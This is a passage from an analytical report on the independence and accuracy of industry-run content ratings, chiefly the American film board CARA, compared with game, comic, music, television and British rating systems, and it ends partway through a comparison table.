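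National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* disputed the Harvard finding with examples from the 1980s. *Adventures in Babysitting* (1987) used the harshest expletive twice and got a PG-13. *Sixteen Candles* and *Big* both used it and got a PG, which the present rule would normally forbid. CARA has become stricter since the 1980s, at least about this word. But these films came out before 1992, so they don't contradict a rise in profanity after that year.

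Nalkur and her co-authors, who studied a longer period and only the most popular films, found ratings creep only for violence. The evidence for ratings creep is therefore stronger for violence than for sex, on which the two studies disagree.

### Guns in PG-13 films

The best-known figures on violence come from *Gun Violence Trends in Movies*, by Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues (2013). They sampled 945 films from the 30 biggest earners of each year from 1950 to 2012 and divided each film into five-minute segments. For films since 1985, the first full year of PG-13, they counted the segments in which a character shot a living target. The coders were not told a film's year or rating, though they could probably guess both for famous films.

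R-rated films averaged 2.15 such segments an hour, out of a possible 12, with no clear trend. Films rated G or PG averaged 1.26, and their rate fell. PG-13 films started at zero in 1985 and 1986, matched R-rated films by 2009 and passed them in 2012.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The sample had only about six PG-13 films a year, and a starting point near zero makes any ratio unstable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where three of the four researchers worked, announced in 2013 that gun violence in PG-13 films had "more than tripled". Its *Gun violence in PG-13 movies continues to climb past R-rated films* (2017) reported that it had more than doubled over the same years, and that PG-13 films still had more gun violence than R-rated ones in 2015.

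A count of shootings doesn't show that the raters became more lenient, because studios could have kept adding bloodless shootings without CARA changing its standard. CARA's rules allow a PG-13 film to be full of shooting if there is little blood or realism. *G.I. Joe: Retaliation* (2013) got a PG-13 with gun violence in nine of its 22 segments. The head of the ratings board told the Associated Press that comic-book violence is "less realistic" and "neither graphic nor brutal".

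They had a commercial reason to do so, because teenagers can see a PG-13 film without a parent. Between 1985–87 and 2013–15, the share of the 30 biggest films rated PG-13 grew from less than a third to more than half, while the share rated R fell from 40 to 23 percent. But bloodless shooting is only part of the explanation, because Nalkur and her co-authors measured how explicit the violence was and found that films that would once have been rated R were increasingly getting a PG-13.

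Newer research covers many more films but does not compare their ratings. Amir Tohidi and colleagues searched the dialogue of 166,534 films from 1970 to 2020 for characters talking about killing. Gardiner reports in *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased* that such talk became more common in every genre, not only in crime films.

The writer Matt Webb had ChatGPT score the ten biggest films of each of the last 50 years by how much danger the characters face, from 1 for embarrassment to 5 for catastrophe. The average rose from 2.77 in the late 1970s to 4.08 in the 2020s, according to Toohey (2026), in *Frozen 2 should be rated R, a writer argues with data*. Webb wants ratings based on that danger, which would give *Frozen 2* an R and *Ferris Bueller's Day Off* a G. Both projects suggest that films in general have become more violent or perilous, which could happen without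 ratings creep.

### Should a rating keep its meaning?

CARA's raters have to judge what parents think now, so a fixed standard would become inaccurate as parents' views changed. Ratings creep is therefore a fault only if ratings change more or faster than those views do.

Parents seem to have become less concerned about sex and violence in films. In an earlier MPAA survey of 1,488 parents, described in Reviewed's *MPAA Study*, 80 percent were very or extremely concerned about graphic sex scenes and 64 percent about graphic violence. By 2025 those figures had fallen to 71 and 49 percent, even though the newer survey included parents of younger children. Concern about violence fell more, which fits the evidence that PG-13 films became more violent.

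However, old ratings become misleading when the standard shifts. A parent who picks *Sixteen Candles* because it is rated PG will hear a word that would now normally require a PG-13. It also matters why parents became more tolerant, because watching the films may have changed their views.

### Growing used to violence

Daniel Romer and colleagues tested how quickly parents get used to disturbing scenes. They showed 1,000 parents six short clips of sex or violence in random order and asked after each one how old a child should be to see the film. The average answer fell from 16.9 years after the first clip to 13.9 after the last for violence, and from 17.2 to 14 for sex, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (2014). Parents who had watched violent clips also became more lenient about sex, and vice versa.

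The clips were shown in random order, so milder clips at the end cannot explain the drop. Some parents may simply have adjusted their answers once they saw what the other clips were like. The experiment took about 20 minutes, so it provides little evidence of how long the change lasts.

The researchers pointed out that CARA's raters could be affected in the same way. Romer suggested that a film might go from an R to a PG-13 just because the raters had watched it twice. This is a particular worry when a studio cuts a film and resubmits it, so CARA's chair may space out the screenings.

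Spacing out the versions of one film does not reduce the total number of films that raters see. CARA rates at least 500 films a year. Five or more raters watch each one, and the board has no more than 13 raters, so the average rater must watch at least 190 films a year. CARA recruits ordinary parents, but this much viewing is very unusual. In the experiment, parents who had seen 11 or more films in the previous week ended up choosing an average age of 12.

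A later experiment suggests that parents can come to accept justified gun violence in films while still finding it unpleasant. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) showed 610 parents four clips of gun violence with the blood and suffering edited out. Half saw shootings that seemed justified, as in *Taken*, and half saw less justified ones, as in *Training Day*. Both groups became more upset from clip to clip, but the parents who saw justified violence also became more willing to let children watch it.

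Even fairly permissive parents set the minimum age at about 15 for justified violence and 16 for unjustified violence, although six of the eight films were rated PG-13. Romer told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2018) that parents might want a new PG-15 rating for intense violence. However, the parents had seen only 90 seconds of each film, while raters judge the whole film. A PG-13 rating is also a warning to parents of younger children and doesn't mean that a film suits every 13-year-old. Parents who were very frequent cinemagoers gave lower minimum ages than the others.

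CARA's surveys are supposed to correct for how watching films for work affects its raters' judgment, but the people surveyed watch films too. PSB asked them to judge what belongs in a PG-13 film "based on your experience with the PG-13 rating". If PG-13 films have become more violent, parents who have watched them will probably accept more violence in their answers, which CARA then uses to train its raters. Parents who rarely watch films would be a useful check, but the survey excluded anyone who had not seen one in the past six months.

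## Who controls the raters

The head of the MPA chooses CARA's chair, with the agreement of the head of Cinema United. The chair uses surveys of parents to train the raters, but parents have no part in choosing the chair. The chair's staff rate films made by the MPA's members.

There are three possible reasons to accept the raters' judgement, even for a director who disagrees with it. The procedure may be fair, with people who have no stake in the result applying the same known rules to everyone. The raters may be accountable, so that the people they affect can learn how they decided, challenge the decision and get bad raters replaced. Or the ratings may be useful. A system can have one of these merits without the others, since secretive raters could still give useful ratings.

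The ratings' usefulness is the easiest to show, because about nine in ten parents call them helpful. Valenti relied on usefulness in *Jack Valenti*, an interview with the Directors Guild of America, where he argued that nothing lasts almost 40 years in a marketplace unless it benefits its users. But a producer who distrusted CARA could not go to another rater that cinemas would accept, so the system might have lasted even if it had been much worse.

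### The chair and the fees

Under CARA's rules, the chair selects the raters, decides how long each one stays, promotes some to senior rater and writes the training course. Whoever appoints the chair has some indirect influence over the whole board. The rules keep members of the MPA and Cinema United out of decisions on individual films, and Valenti said he never overruled a rating.

Mosk wrote that as chairman he had never felt any pressure to favour the studios. He thought they had good reason to keep the system honest, because they did not want competing rating systems or a return to government censors. That argument is good for the studios as a group but weaker for a single studio, which gets all the benefit of a mild rating for its own film and suffers only part of the damage to the system's reputation.

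The early chairs had a great deal of power. *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*, by Evelyn Renold, a student intern on the board for three months in 1971, describes how Aaron Stern ran it. Stern, a psychiatrist, rated *Fiddler on the Roof* alone while travelling, and the other raters never saw it. Advertisements for the film carried its G rating before Stern had watched it. The raters agreed on an X for *The Last Picture Show*, but Columbia negotiated with Stern and got an R without cutting anything. When all but one of the raters voted to give *Black Jesus* an R, Stern overruled them and made it an X.

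Stephen Farber, the earlier intern, told a similar story about Stern's predecessor, Eugene Dougherty. The board would settle on a rating and then discover that Dougherty was promising the studio a milder one in return for cuts. According to Farber, the other raters didn't mind, because they thought the decision was his to make.

Renold and Farber both became critics of the system, but they served under different chairs and their accounts agree. The current rules would prevent most of what they described, since several raters must watch each film and fill in ballots before they discuss it. But CARA keeps the ballots confidential, so outsiders have to trust that the raters follow the rules.

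CARA argues that relying on producers' fees makes it independent, because the board funds itself. But this means producers pay the people who rate their films. Piepenburg calls it "almost laughable" to expect the studios and their trade body to ignore their profits when rating films.

A producer pays CARA the same fee for a G as for an NC-17, and cannot take the film to a more lenient rater. Bond issuers can choose among competing rating agencies, and AI developers can often choose who evaluates their models, so both have much more leverage over their raters than film producers do. The MPA's power to appoint CARA's chair threatens its independence more than the fees do.

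### The Appeals Board

The head of the MPA, who appoints CARA's chair, also chairs the board that hears appeals against CARA's ratings. Studios and cinemas hold most of its seats. The table shows the largest board that CARA's rules allow, given that the MPA had seven members in April 2026. Each company or organisation has one vote.

| Group | People | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| MPA and its member studios | 22 | 8 |
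| Cinema United and eight cinema companies | 25 | 9 |
| Independent film companies and their trade body | 9 | 5 |
| Organisations outside the film business | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 64 | 26 |

If all members took part, studios and cinemas would have 17 of the 26 votes. Actual panels are much smaller, and a hearing can go ahead with nobody from outside the industry. The heads of the MPA and Cinema United also choose which independent companies and outside organisations get seats.

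CARA's *The Movie Rating System* (2010) explains that people from the industry hear appeals because they know how films are sold and shown, and because cinema staff hear parents' complaints. Kirby Dick, who directed the 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*, objected that their companies have the most to gain from influencing a rating. A review in the National Catholic Register complained that his film ignored the cinema owners' part in the system. Cinema owners' interests differ somewhat from the studios', since they have to face parents after a misleading rating, but they also sell more tickets when teenagers can come in alone.

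Renold thought the early Appeals Board protected expensive films. The board lowered the R for *Papillon*, a violent prison drama that cost $13 million, but kept the R for *Harry and Tonto* and two other fairly cheap films. Four films chosen by a critic are weak evidence, and later boards sided with small films such as *Gunner Palace* and *Blue Valentine*.

The appeals board can correct only ratings that are too strict, because nobody may appeal for a stricter one. A parent who thinks an R should have been an NC-17 can do little except write to CARA.

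### Secrecy and the 2006 documentary

CARA says it withholds most raters' names to protect them from pressure. In *Rated R for ridiculous*, Dick replied that judges and school board officials make important decisions under their own names, and that publicity makes improper influence easier to discover.

His documentary gave some support to that argument. Dick hired private investigators to identify the raters, and found that the association was breaking its own rule that raters must have school-age children. He also submitted the documentary for rating. It got an NC-17 for its clips from other films, and the Appeals Board unanimously upheld the rating. Segrest's *MPAA Exposed! Kirby Dick Sticks It to the Ratings System* describes board members arriving in a van with blacked-out windows and refusing to give Dick their names. Two clergymen regularly attended the appeal hearings. Dick added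 the story of the appeal to his film, so it was no longer the version rated NC-17, and released it unrated.

Raters are more like jurors than judges, because they are ordinary people whom a studio or campaign group might try to pressure. But jurors usually hear one case, and lawyers can question them first, whereas raters may judge films for seven years. CARA could keep raters' names secret and still publish how many voted for each rating, which would at least show which decisions were close.

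In January 2007 the association and the cinema owners announced changes to the ratings system. CinemaBlend's *Documentary Forces MPAA To Make Changes* quotes Dan Glickman, then the association's head, admitting that the documentary had shown "we probably haven't done as much as we can" to explain the system. Dick and his producer, Eddie Schmidt, called almost all of the changes cosmetic. The table compares their replies, reprinted in *Director Unconvinced Of MPAA’s Proposed Ratings Revisions* (Drees, 2007), with the 2020 rules.

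| Change announced in 2007 | Dick and Schmidt's reply | Position under the 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Filmmakers may cite other films on appeal | Welcome | Allowed, with advance notice |
| Raters leave once their children are grown | The chair and senior raters have grown children too | Chair and senior raters are exempt |
| Senior raters' names go online | Most raters remain secret | Only the chair and senior raters are public |
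| Outsiders join the Appeals Board | Too few to matter | The two trade bodies' heads choose them |
| More observers may attend appeals | Why are clergy there at all? | Up to three organisations may watch but not speak or vote |
| Raters get formal training | Who will train them, and to what standard? | The chair writes the course, based on parents' standards |

The right to cite other films was a limited gain for filmmakers. According to the Benton Institute's *Hollywood Rethinks Its Ratings Process* (2007), officials would not promise to follow earlier ratings. The Associated Press's *MPAA to Become More Accessible to Filmmakers* (2007) reports that the association also published its rules and made Scott Young its filmmaker liaison.

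The guide that CARA put online in 2025 defines the words in the rating descriptors, so parents and filmmakers can look up the difference between "bloody" and "strong bloody" violence. It also gives more detail on sexual assault, drugs and guns. Young, by then a ratings consultant, called it "the most information that they've ever given out", Deseret News reported. CARA now explains its standards in more detail, but it still doesn't publish the votes or its reasons for a particular rating.

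### Do large studios get milder ratings?

This complaint is older than the ratings. In 1946 Mary Pickford, the actress and co-owner of United Artists, accused the Production Code's administrators of favouring the five biggest studios.

*The Exorcist*, Warner Bros.' 1973 horror film about a possessed girl, got an R, which many people thought too lenient. Renold took the rating as a sign that the board went easy on films that mattered to a studio's finances. The director LaMont Johnson was furious that his family film about Africa had received the same rating for four frames in which a boy's penis was barely visible.

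Renold's own account suggests a less sinister explanation than favouritism. The guidelines she saw in 1971 required an X for sexual intercourse and at least an R for nudity, but she mentions no similar rule for violence or horror. Raters who followed those guidelines could give an R to both a terrifying film and a harmless one with a glimpse of nudity.

Matt Stone, who made *South Park* with Trey Parker, said in the 2006 documentary that the raters gave the pair's independent comedy *Orgazmo* an NC-17 and would not tell them what to cut. When the pair made *South Park: Bigger, Longer & Uncut* for Paramount, the raters sent detailed notes, and the film got an R. Stone thought the two films were treated differently because Paramount was a member of the association.

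He may have been right, but the films may also have needed different advice. Renold recalled that the raters listed particular shots to remove from some films, but let filmmakers choose their own cuts when the problem was the total amount of nudity or swearing. *Orgazmo*, about a Mormon missionary who stars in a pornographic film, could easily have had that problem. By 2010, CARA said that senior raters gave filmmakers specific explanations of their ratings.

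*The Ratings Game* (Waguespack and Sorenson, 2011) compared films with similar amounts of sex, violence and swearing, as scored by the review service Kids-in-Mind. The sample had 2,404 films, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?*. For a given level of content, films from the association's members got milder ratings than films from independent distributors. Films by producers and directors at the centre of the industry also got milder ratings, while films by directors who had often made R-rated films got stricter ones.

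Big-studio films on the borderline between PG-13 and R were 26 percent less likely to get an R than independent ones. If half of the borderline independent films got an R, only 37 percent of the studio films would. In the University of Maryland's *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood’s Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010), Sorenson said a moderately explicit film "might be twice as likely" to get an R if an independent company distributed it. That was an example for one content score, so the 26 percent figure is probably a better guide to borderline films in general.

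The researchers suggested that raters might give in to powerful studios, be impressed by famous names, or expect directors to keep making the kind of film they made before. CARA hides the raters from the filmmakers, but it can't keep the raters from learning who made a film, because they see the stars and the credits.

Skilful editing could produce the same gap without any bias. Suppose two films have the same Kids-in-Mind score and each uses the harshest expletive twice. A studio that removes one use may get a PG-13, although the film's score barely changes. An independent company that can't afford another edit keeps the R. Mosk acknowledged that some producers lack the "time, inclination, or ability" to re-edit, but said this had nothing to do with the system's fairness. If editing explains the gap, the independent company is still worse off, but the remedy would be help with editing rather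 than new raters. Researchers would need the raters' votes from before any cuts to tell whether the gap comes from editing or bias.

Sorenson's best-known comparison is a poor one because both films came from members of the association. He pointed out that *Lost in Translation* got an R while *Must Love Dogs*, which he considered equally risqué, got a PG-13. *Must Love Dogs* came from Warner Bros., and *Lost in Translation* came from Focus Features, a subsidiary of Universal.

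Valenti said that studio producers often accused the raters of favouring independents, and that a system that favoured one side would have collapsed. But complaints from both sides don't show that a system is neutral, and the study is better evidence than either side's complaints. It strongly supports the claim that independents are at a disadvantage, though its evidence that the raters are to blame is weaker.

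Industry involvement does not seem to make ratings milder overall. *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2011) compared mainstream films in nine countries from 1996 to 2000. The industry had some role in ratings in both the United States and France, but the average minimum age was about 14 in the United States, the highest of the nine, and under two in France, the lowest. This does not contradict Waguespack and Sorenson, because a board can be strict overall and still favour some companies.

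### Who has no say

The ratings are supposed to protect children, but the raters ask what parents think. The MPAA wrote in 2018 that the system took in the views of "all relevant stakeholders", and named cinema owners, filmmakers and religious and political communities. Even the figures for children in CARA's latest survey came from their parents. Valenti did create internships in 1969 to give young filmgoers some representation on the board. One intern, Renold, was meant to stay a year but resigned after three months because, she wrote, the board did not tolerate dissent.

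Experts could represent children's interests, though not their opinions. *Applying social science research to film ratings* and Nalkur and her co-authors both favour judging harm to children over predicting what offends parents. Valenti rejected expert raters, saying "I don't want social scientists." Richard Heffner, who ran the ratings for two decades, eventually decided that the system was failing to protect children and called for expert advice on violence and teenagers. Mosk answered that parents are responsible for their children, and that CARA only tells them what other parents would probably think.

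Expert raters might not be as strict as these critics hope. Leenders and Eliashberg found that boards with experts in children's health, psychology or sociology gave milder ratings than boards of laypeople. Only France and Italy had such experts, though, so the milder ratings may instead reflect a more relaxed attitude to films in those two countries.

Independent filmmakers submit most of the films that CARA rates but have little control over the rules. Anyone may propose a change, but only the heads of the MPA and Cinema United can make one. Independent companies agree to the rules when they submit a film, but Law Journal Newsletters (2011) notes that they do so to avoid the trouble of releasing it unrated. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they think the system is fair.

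Only the producer or distributor can appeal a rating, and a large studio's director who lacks the right to the final cut may have to accept whatever changes the studio agrees to. Renold wrote that studios sometimes used the ratings board to force through cuts they wanted anyway.

Those cuts also affect adults who watch films without children. The board rated 107 films during Renold's three months, and 48 were cut to get a milder rating. One was Sam Peckinpah's *Straw Dogs*, which lost most of the second of two rapes. Renold thought the cut obscured the scene's meaning, because the woman's horror at the second attack contrasts with her response to the first.

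CARA's defence is that the studio chose to make the cuts and could have released the film uncut with an X. Adults can also often buy an uncut version later. But an adult who went to see *Straw Dogs* in 1971 got a version edited to avoid a rating meant to keep children out, and the raters had no reason to consider what that viewer lost.

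## Industry ratings for games, comics, music and television

CARA's raters watch each film in full, cinemas can refuse to show it, and the MPA can punish a distributor who breaks the rules. Other industries have run rating systems that lack one or more of these features, and their results help show which features matter.

### Boxed games

The American games industry set up the ESRB in 1994, after senators held hearings on *Mortal Kombat* and other violent games. Its raters can't see everything in a game the way CARA's raters can watch a whole film, because a game may take 50 hours to finish and two players may see different things in it. The ESRB therefore depends on publishers to disclose what their games contain.

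According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher of a boxed game answers a questionnaire about violence, sex, language and gambling, and about context, such as what the game rewards. The publisher also sends a video of typical play, which must include the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. Staff then confirm it, sometimes after comparing the game with similar ones. The publisher can accept the rating or change the game and resubmit it. After release, testers may play the game to check that the publisher left nothing out.

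The ESRB can fine a publisher up to $1 million for incomplete disclosure. It can also make publishers pull advertisements or remake packaging if they break its marketing rules, according to the Entertainment Software Association's *Safer Internet Day*.

Console makers and shops enforce game ratings. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo require a rating for every game on their consoles and do not allow those rated AO, for adults only. Most large shops also refuse AO games, and by 2011 they were turning away nearly nine in ten of the underage shoppers sent by the FTC to buy an M-rated game. An AO rating can hurt a game more than an NC-17 rating hurts a film, because a film distributor can look for an independent cinema, but a console runs only software that its maker has approved. The publisher can then release the game only on PC.

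### The hidden scene in *San Andreas*

*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* came out in October 2004 with an M rating. In June 2005 a Dutch programmer released Hot Coffee, a small modification to the PC version that let players take part in a crude sex scene. The developer, Rockstar Games, blamed hackers. But players soon reached the same scene on the PlayStation 2 with a cheat device, so Rockstar must have left it on the disc and only blocked access. Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, had not disclosed the scene to the ESRB.

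On 20 July the ESRB changed the rating to AO. Walmart, Target and Best Buy stopped selling the game, and Take-Two produced a new M-rated version without the scene. The FTC settled with the company in 2006 without fining it. The shops hurt Take-Two far more than any regulator did, because the returned copies cost it tens of millions of dollars, much more than even today's maximum fine.

Publishers must now disclose relevant material on the disc even if players can't normally reach it. This rule closes the gap in the questionnaire, but the ESRB still relies on the publisher's honesty. The raters had not found the scene, and no one else at the ESRB found it in the eight months before an outsider published a way to play it.

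### Rating by questionnaire

According to its timeline, the ESRB began rating downloadable console games automatically in 2011. It later joined its counterparts abroad in the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which extended the method to app stores. A developer who wants to sell a game on Google Play fills in one questionnaire, and software turns the answers into a rating for each region. The strategy game *Guns of Glory*, for example, got a 10+ under the American rules and a 7 under the European ones.

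No rater looks at the game before release. Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), the ESRB's European counterpart, argues that human review is not feasible for stores that receive thousands of new products a day. The ESRB says it tests products after release and can quickly correct a wrong rating in the store, which it considers effective enforcement.

### Missing loot-box labels

Loot boxes are random rewards that players pay for, and critics compare them to gambling. In April 2020 the ESRB and PEGI announced a label for games that sell them, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)", and the IARC later adopted it. Whether a game sells loot boxes is mostly a question of fact, so the label is a good test of whether a rating system gets simple facts right.

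*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) first compared how two ratings boards, PEGI and the ESRB, had labelled the same games. Of 66 games that both had rated, they disagreed about 40. Most of the disagreements were over older games, because PEGI had invited publishers to label them and the ESRB had not. Among the 31 games that both boards had a fair chance to label, they disagreed about five. One was *Genshin Impact*, one of the world's highest-earning games, in which players pay for random draws to get new characters. The publisher had not told the ESRB about the draws, the ESRB missed them, and the game went without an ESRB label for more than two years.

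Xiao then examined Google Play, where developers rate their own games. He picked 100 games at random from 173 that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. In January 2023, 71 of them had no label. He played all 71 and found loot boxes still on sale in every one.

The IARC replied that its rule covered only games submitted for rating after February 2022. It accepted that only three of the games he reported should already have had the label. Under that interpretation, most of the developers had broken no rule. But a parent looking at a store page can't tell when a developer filled in the questionnaire, and all 29 games that did carry the label were also older. The developers of the unlabelled games had all updated them since February 2022, so the IARC could have asked them again.

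The 71 percent applies to popular games already known for loot boxes, and the failure rate for the whole store could be higher or lower. Xiao reported 84 games, including some from outside his sample, and the IARC agreed to label 79 of them within weeks. It labelled the English version of *Castle Clash*, which he had reported, but not the other 14 versions on sale. The ESRB told him that nobody had ever complained to it about a wrong label, even though *Genshin Impact* had millions of players, which suggests that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that ratings are accurate.

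Xiao's later study, *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels*, also found unsatisfactory labelling in the stores run by Epic, Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft.

### Rules without an enforcer

In 2022 the British government chose not to legislate on loot boxes, giving the industry another chance to regulate itself. In July 2023 the trade body Ukie published 11 principles and gave companies a year to comply. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Britain in January 2024, before the deadline, and again from July.

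More than 80 games in each sample had loot boxes. The share that disclosed them on the store page rose from 9.6 percent in the first sample to 23.5 percent in the second. In the second sample, only seven of 81 games gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found. None required a parent's consent before a 17-year-old bought one, although a few had players confirm that they were adults.

Xiao and Lund had sent the government and Ukie a list of the rule-breaking games in June 2024. All 81 stayed on sale after the deadline. Ukie had threatened offenders with removal from app stores and "severe fines", but it could impose neither and depended on Apple, Google and the rating boards to act. Disclosure seems to have improved largely because of outside pressure. In the July sample, 19 of the 68 games that researchers had previously studied disclosed their loot boxes, compared with none of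 the 13 that they had not studied.

Laws have had mixed results. In 2021, 95.6 percent of leading iPhone games with loot boxes in China published the odds, as Chinese law required, compared with 64 percent in Britain, where only Apple's rules required it. Belgium treats paid loot boxes as illegal gambling, yet 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there still sold them in mid-2022. Xiao and Lund blame understaffing at the gambling regulator, which cannot police thousands of foreign developers. The Belgian law, like Ukie's principles, is weak because nobody enforces it.

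### Loot boxes and age ratings

At first the label had no effect on a game's age rating, so a football game with loot boxes could be rated suitable for three-year-olds. Since June 2026, PEGI has rated new games with paid random items 16 by default, and sometimes 18. British shops cannot legally sell a game rated 16 to a younger child, as VGC's *All games with loot boxes in them will be rated* explains. The football game *FC 27* was rated 16, while earlier games in the series had always been rated 3, according to Raisbeck's *FC 27 age rating explained* (2026).

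*Paid Random Items* (Steininger, 2026) reports that in October PEGI also began raising the ratings of digital-only games already on sale. One of them was *Pokémon Go*, according to VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026). Three years earlier, the IARC had told Xiao that the game did not even need the label. Re-rating old games answers one of Xiao's main criticisms, though it is too early to know how many PEGI will miss.

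PEGI's new criteria cover how a game treats its players as well as its content. A game with time-limited offers gets at least a 12, but Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update* notes that this minimum falls to 7 if the game blocks spending until a parent allows it. An online game that gives players no way to block or report others gets an 18. Publishers can therefore get a lower rating by adding a safeguard, whereas film-makers usually do so by cutting a scene. Germany's board has used similar criteria since 2023, and they raised the rating of about one in three affected games, according to Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026).

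### Comics

The comics industry chose certification. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a book blaming comics for juvenile delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. Most publishers then formed an association and adopted the Comics Code, which banned vampires, zombies and titles containing the word "horror". The association's staff read each comic before it went to the printer and could demand changes. A comic that passed carried a seal on its cover.

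The association had no legal power, but most of the wholesalers who supplied newsstands would not handle a comic without the seal. EC Comics, which specialised in horror and crime, soon gave up comics. It kept *Mad* by turning it into a magazine, which the Code did not cover. Dell, the largest publisher, never joined, but wholesalers took its comics anyway because it published Disney characters and had a wholesome reputation. Wholesalers evidently wanted protection from angry parents, and a publisher's good reputation could provide that without the seal.

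Marvel ran a Spider-Man story against drug abuse in 1971 at the suggestion of a federal health official. The Code banned any mention of drugs, so Marvel published the three issues without the seal. They sold well, and the association relaxed the rule the same year.

Specialist comic shops did more lasting damage to the Code. They spread in the 1970s and 1980s and bought from their own distributors, who did not ask for a seal, so publishers could reach most of their readers without one. Marvel left in 2001 and began rating its own comics. DC and Archie, the last two publishers, left in 2011, and the Code ended. Hollywood's Production Code had lost its power in much the same way, after the studios had to sell their cinemas.

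### Music

Record companies decide whether an album needs a "Parental Advisory" label. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, agreed to warnings in 1985 after a campaign by Washington parents led by Tipper Gore. It introduced a standard label in 1990, owns the design, and publishes guidance on when to use the label. No panel listens to the music, and a company that leaves the label off faces no penalty.

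The music industry's Parental Advisory label names no minimum age and doesn't distinguish between swearing, sex and violence. Few shops refused a sale because of it, and even in 2012 nearly half of the underage shoppers the FTC sent to test shops were able to buy a labelled CD. Walmart, however, refused to stock labelled albums, which changed what many people could buy and led record companies to make edited versions for it.

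### Television

American television networks and producers rate their own programmes. In 1996 Congress gave the industry a year to devise an acceptable system and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write one if it failed. The industry produced a scale from TV-Y, for all children, to TV-MA, for mature audiences, and the FCC accepted it in 1998.

In MPA, NAB and NCTA's *Joint Comments* (2026), the trade bodies of the studios, broadcasters and cable companies describe how television ratings work. Staff at a network follow a programme from the script onwards and rate each episode when it is ready to air. They do not rate news, sport or advertisements. The network puts the rating on the screen and in the signal, where a device called the V-chip can read it and block programmes according to the parent's settings. Federal rules have required manufacturers to include the chip in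 all but the smallest new televisions since 2000, but the law leaves the ratings to the industry.

In 2024, 40 percent of parents said they used the V-chip or a cable company's controls, up from 26 percent in 2020. The figures come from a survey of 1,062 parents for the industry's own monitoring board. For parents who don't use these controls, a rating is only information, because a television set can't detect who is watching.

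The monitoring board handles complaints and can press a network to change a rating, but it cannot fine anyone. The heads of the three trade bodies take turns as its chair. Since 2020 it has also checked programmes chosen at random, which has led to about two changes a year. The trade bodies take this as a sign of consistency, but they did not say how many programmes the board checked, so two changes a year could be a very good result or a poor one. They also pointed to the low number of complaints, about a dozen in 2025. The ESRB's experience with *Genshin Impact* is a reason for caution about relying on complaint numbers.

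In April 2026, the FCC (2026) asked for comments on whether television ratings still served parents. It noted that 12 of the ratings board's 16 members were media companies or their trade associations, and asked whether more faith-based organisations should join. It also asked whether children's programmes with "gender identity themes" should carry a different rating or a descriptor.

The industry replied that the FCC's authority to set ratings had lapsed when it accepted the voluntary system in 1998. Senator Edward Markey (2026) made a similar case. In a letter published by the Congressional Equality Caucus (2026), 68 members of Congress told the FCC that it lacked the authority. Another 47 members, all Republicans, wrote in support of the review, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *House GOP Members Demand FCC-Enforced ‘Gender Ideology’ Warnings* (2026). The dispute continued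 into late September, when the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said he was "deeply concerned" by the Democrats' position, according to Jacobson's *Carr Slams D.C. Democrats Over TV Gender Identity Concerns* (2026).

The critics have the better legal argument. The 1996 law ruled out ratings based on political or religious content and let the FCC step in only if the industry failed to act. But the FCC also decides on broadcasters' licences, so networks may change their labels without being ordered to. It is fair to question the board's make-up, whatever the FCC's motives, because the companies that rate the programmes also dominate it, and it checks their ratings.

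### Britain

British film companies set up a private board in 1912, now the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), to deal with local censorship. Local councils license cinemas on the condition that they follow the board's age limits. In 1921 a court ruled that a council could not ban every film that lacked the board's certificate, because that handed the council's power to a private body. A few years later another court accepted a similar condition because the council had kept the right to overrule the board. These rulings came more than 80 years before Judge Rosenbaum raised the problem of delegation in Minnesota.

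Councils rarely use that right, but it has made a difference. Westminster banned David Cronenberg's *Crash* in the 1990s although the board had passed it for adults. In 2002 several councils let younger children see *Spider-Man*, which the board had restricted to those aged 12 and over. Later that year the board introduced the 12A, which lets under-12s in with an adult.

Home video has a stricter rule. Under the Video Recordings Act 1984, it is a crime to sell or rent out most films on tape or disc unless the BBFC has classified them, so the board's decision is in effect a licence. The board must consider harm to viewers and to society when it makes that decision.

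*Straw Dogs* shows the difference. The board passed it for adults in cinemas in 1971, but in 1999 refused to classify a video of the version cut for American cinemas. It thought the American cuts made the woman seem to enjoy being raped, an objection close to Renold's. No British shop could legally sell the film for more than a decade, until the board passed the uncut version in 2002.

The horror game *Manhunt 2* was submitted to the American and British ratings boards in 2007. The ESRB gave it an AO, which left it legal to sell, but Sony and Nintendo did not allow AO games on their consoles, so Rockstar cut it and got an M. In Britain, the BBFC refused to classify the game, and then refused an edited version. Rockstar appealed to an independent committee, which overruled the board, and the edited game went on sale in 2008 with an 18. Sony and Nintendo had blocked the original game in America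 as effectively as the law had in Britain, but they offered no independent appeal.

PEGI took over legal responsibility for British game ratings in 2012, according to Esports Legal News. Streaming services fall outside the 1984 law. Netflix rates its own British catalogue, using staff and software that apply the BBFC's standards, and the BBFC audits the results. Like the IARC's system, this arrangement can handle large numbers of titles, but it also includes routine checks by an outside body.

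### The systems compared

| System | Who assesses | Who can refuse the product | Sanction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed games (US) | ESRB raters, using the publisher's answers and video | Console makers and shops | Fine of up to $1 million | Shops withdrew *San Andreas* after its re-rating |
| Games on Google Play | The developer, by questionnaire | Google | Corrected rating or removal | 71 of 100 games with loot boxes had no label |
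| Comics (US) | The association's staff, before printing | Wholesalers | No seal | Ended in 2011, after comic shops bypassed wholesalers |
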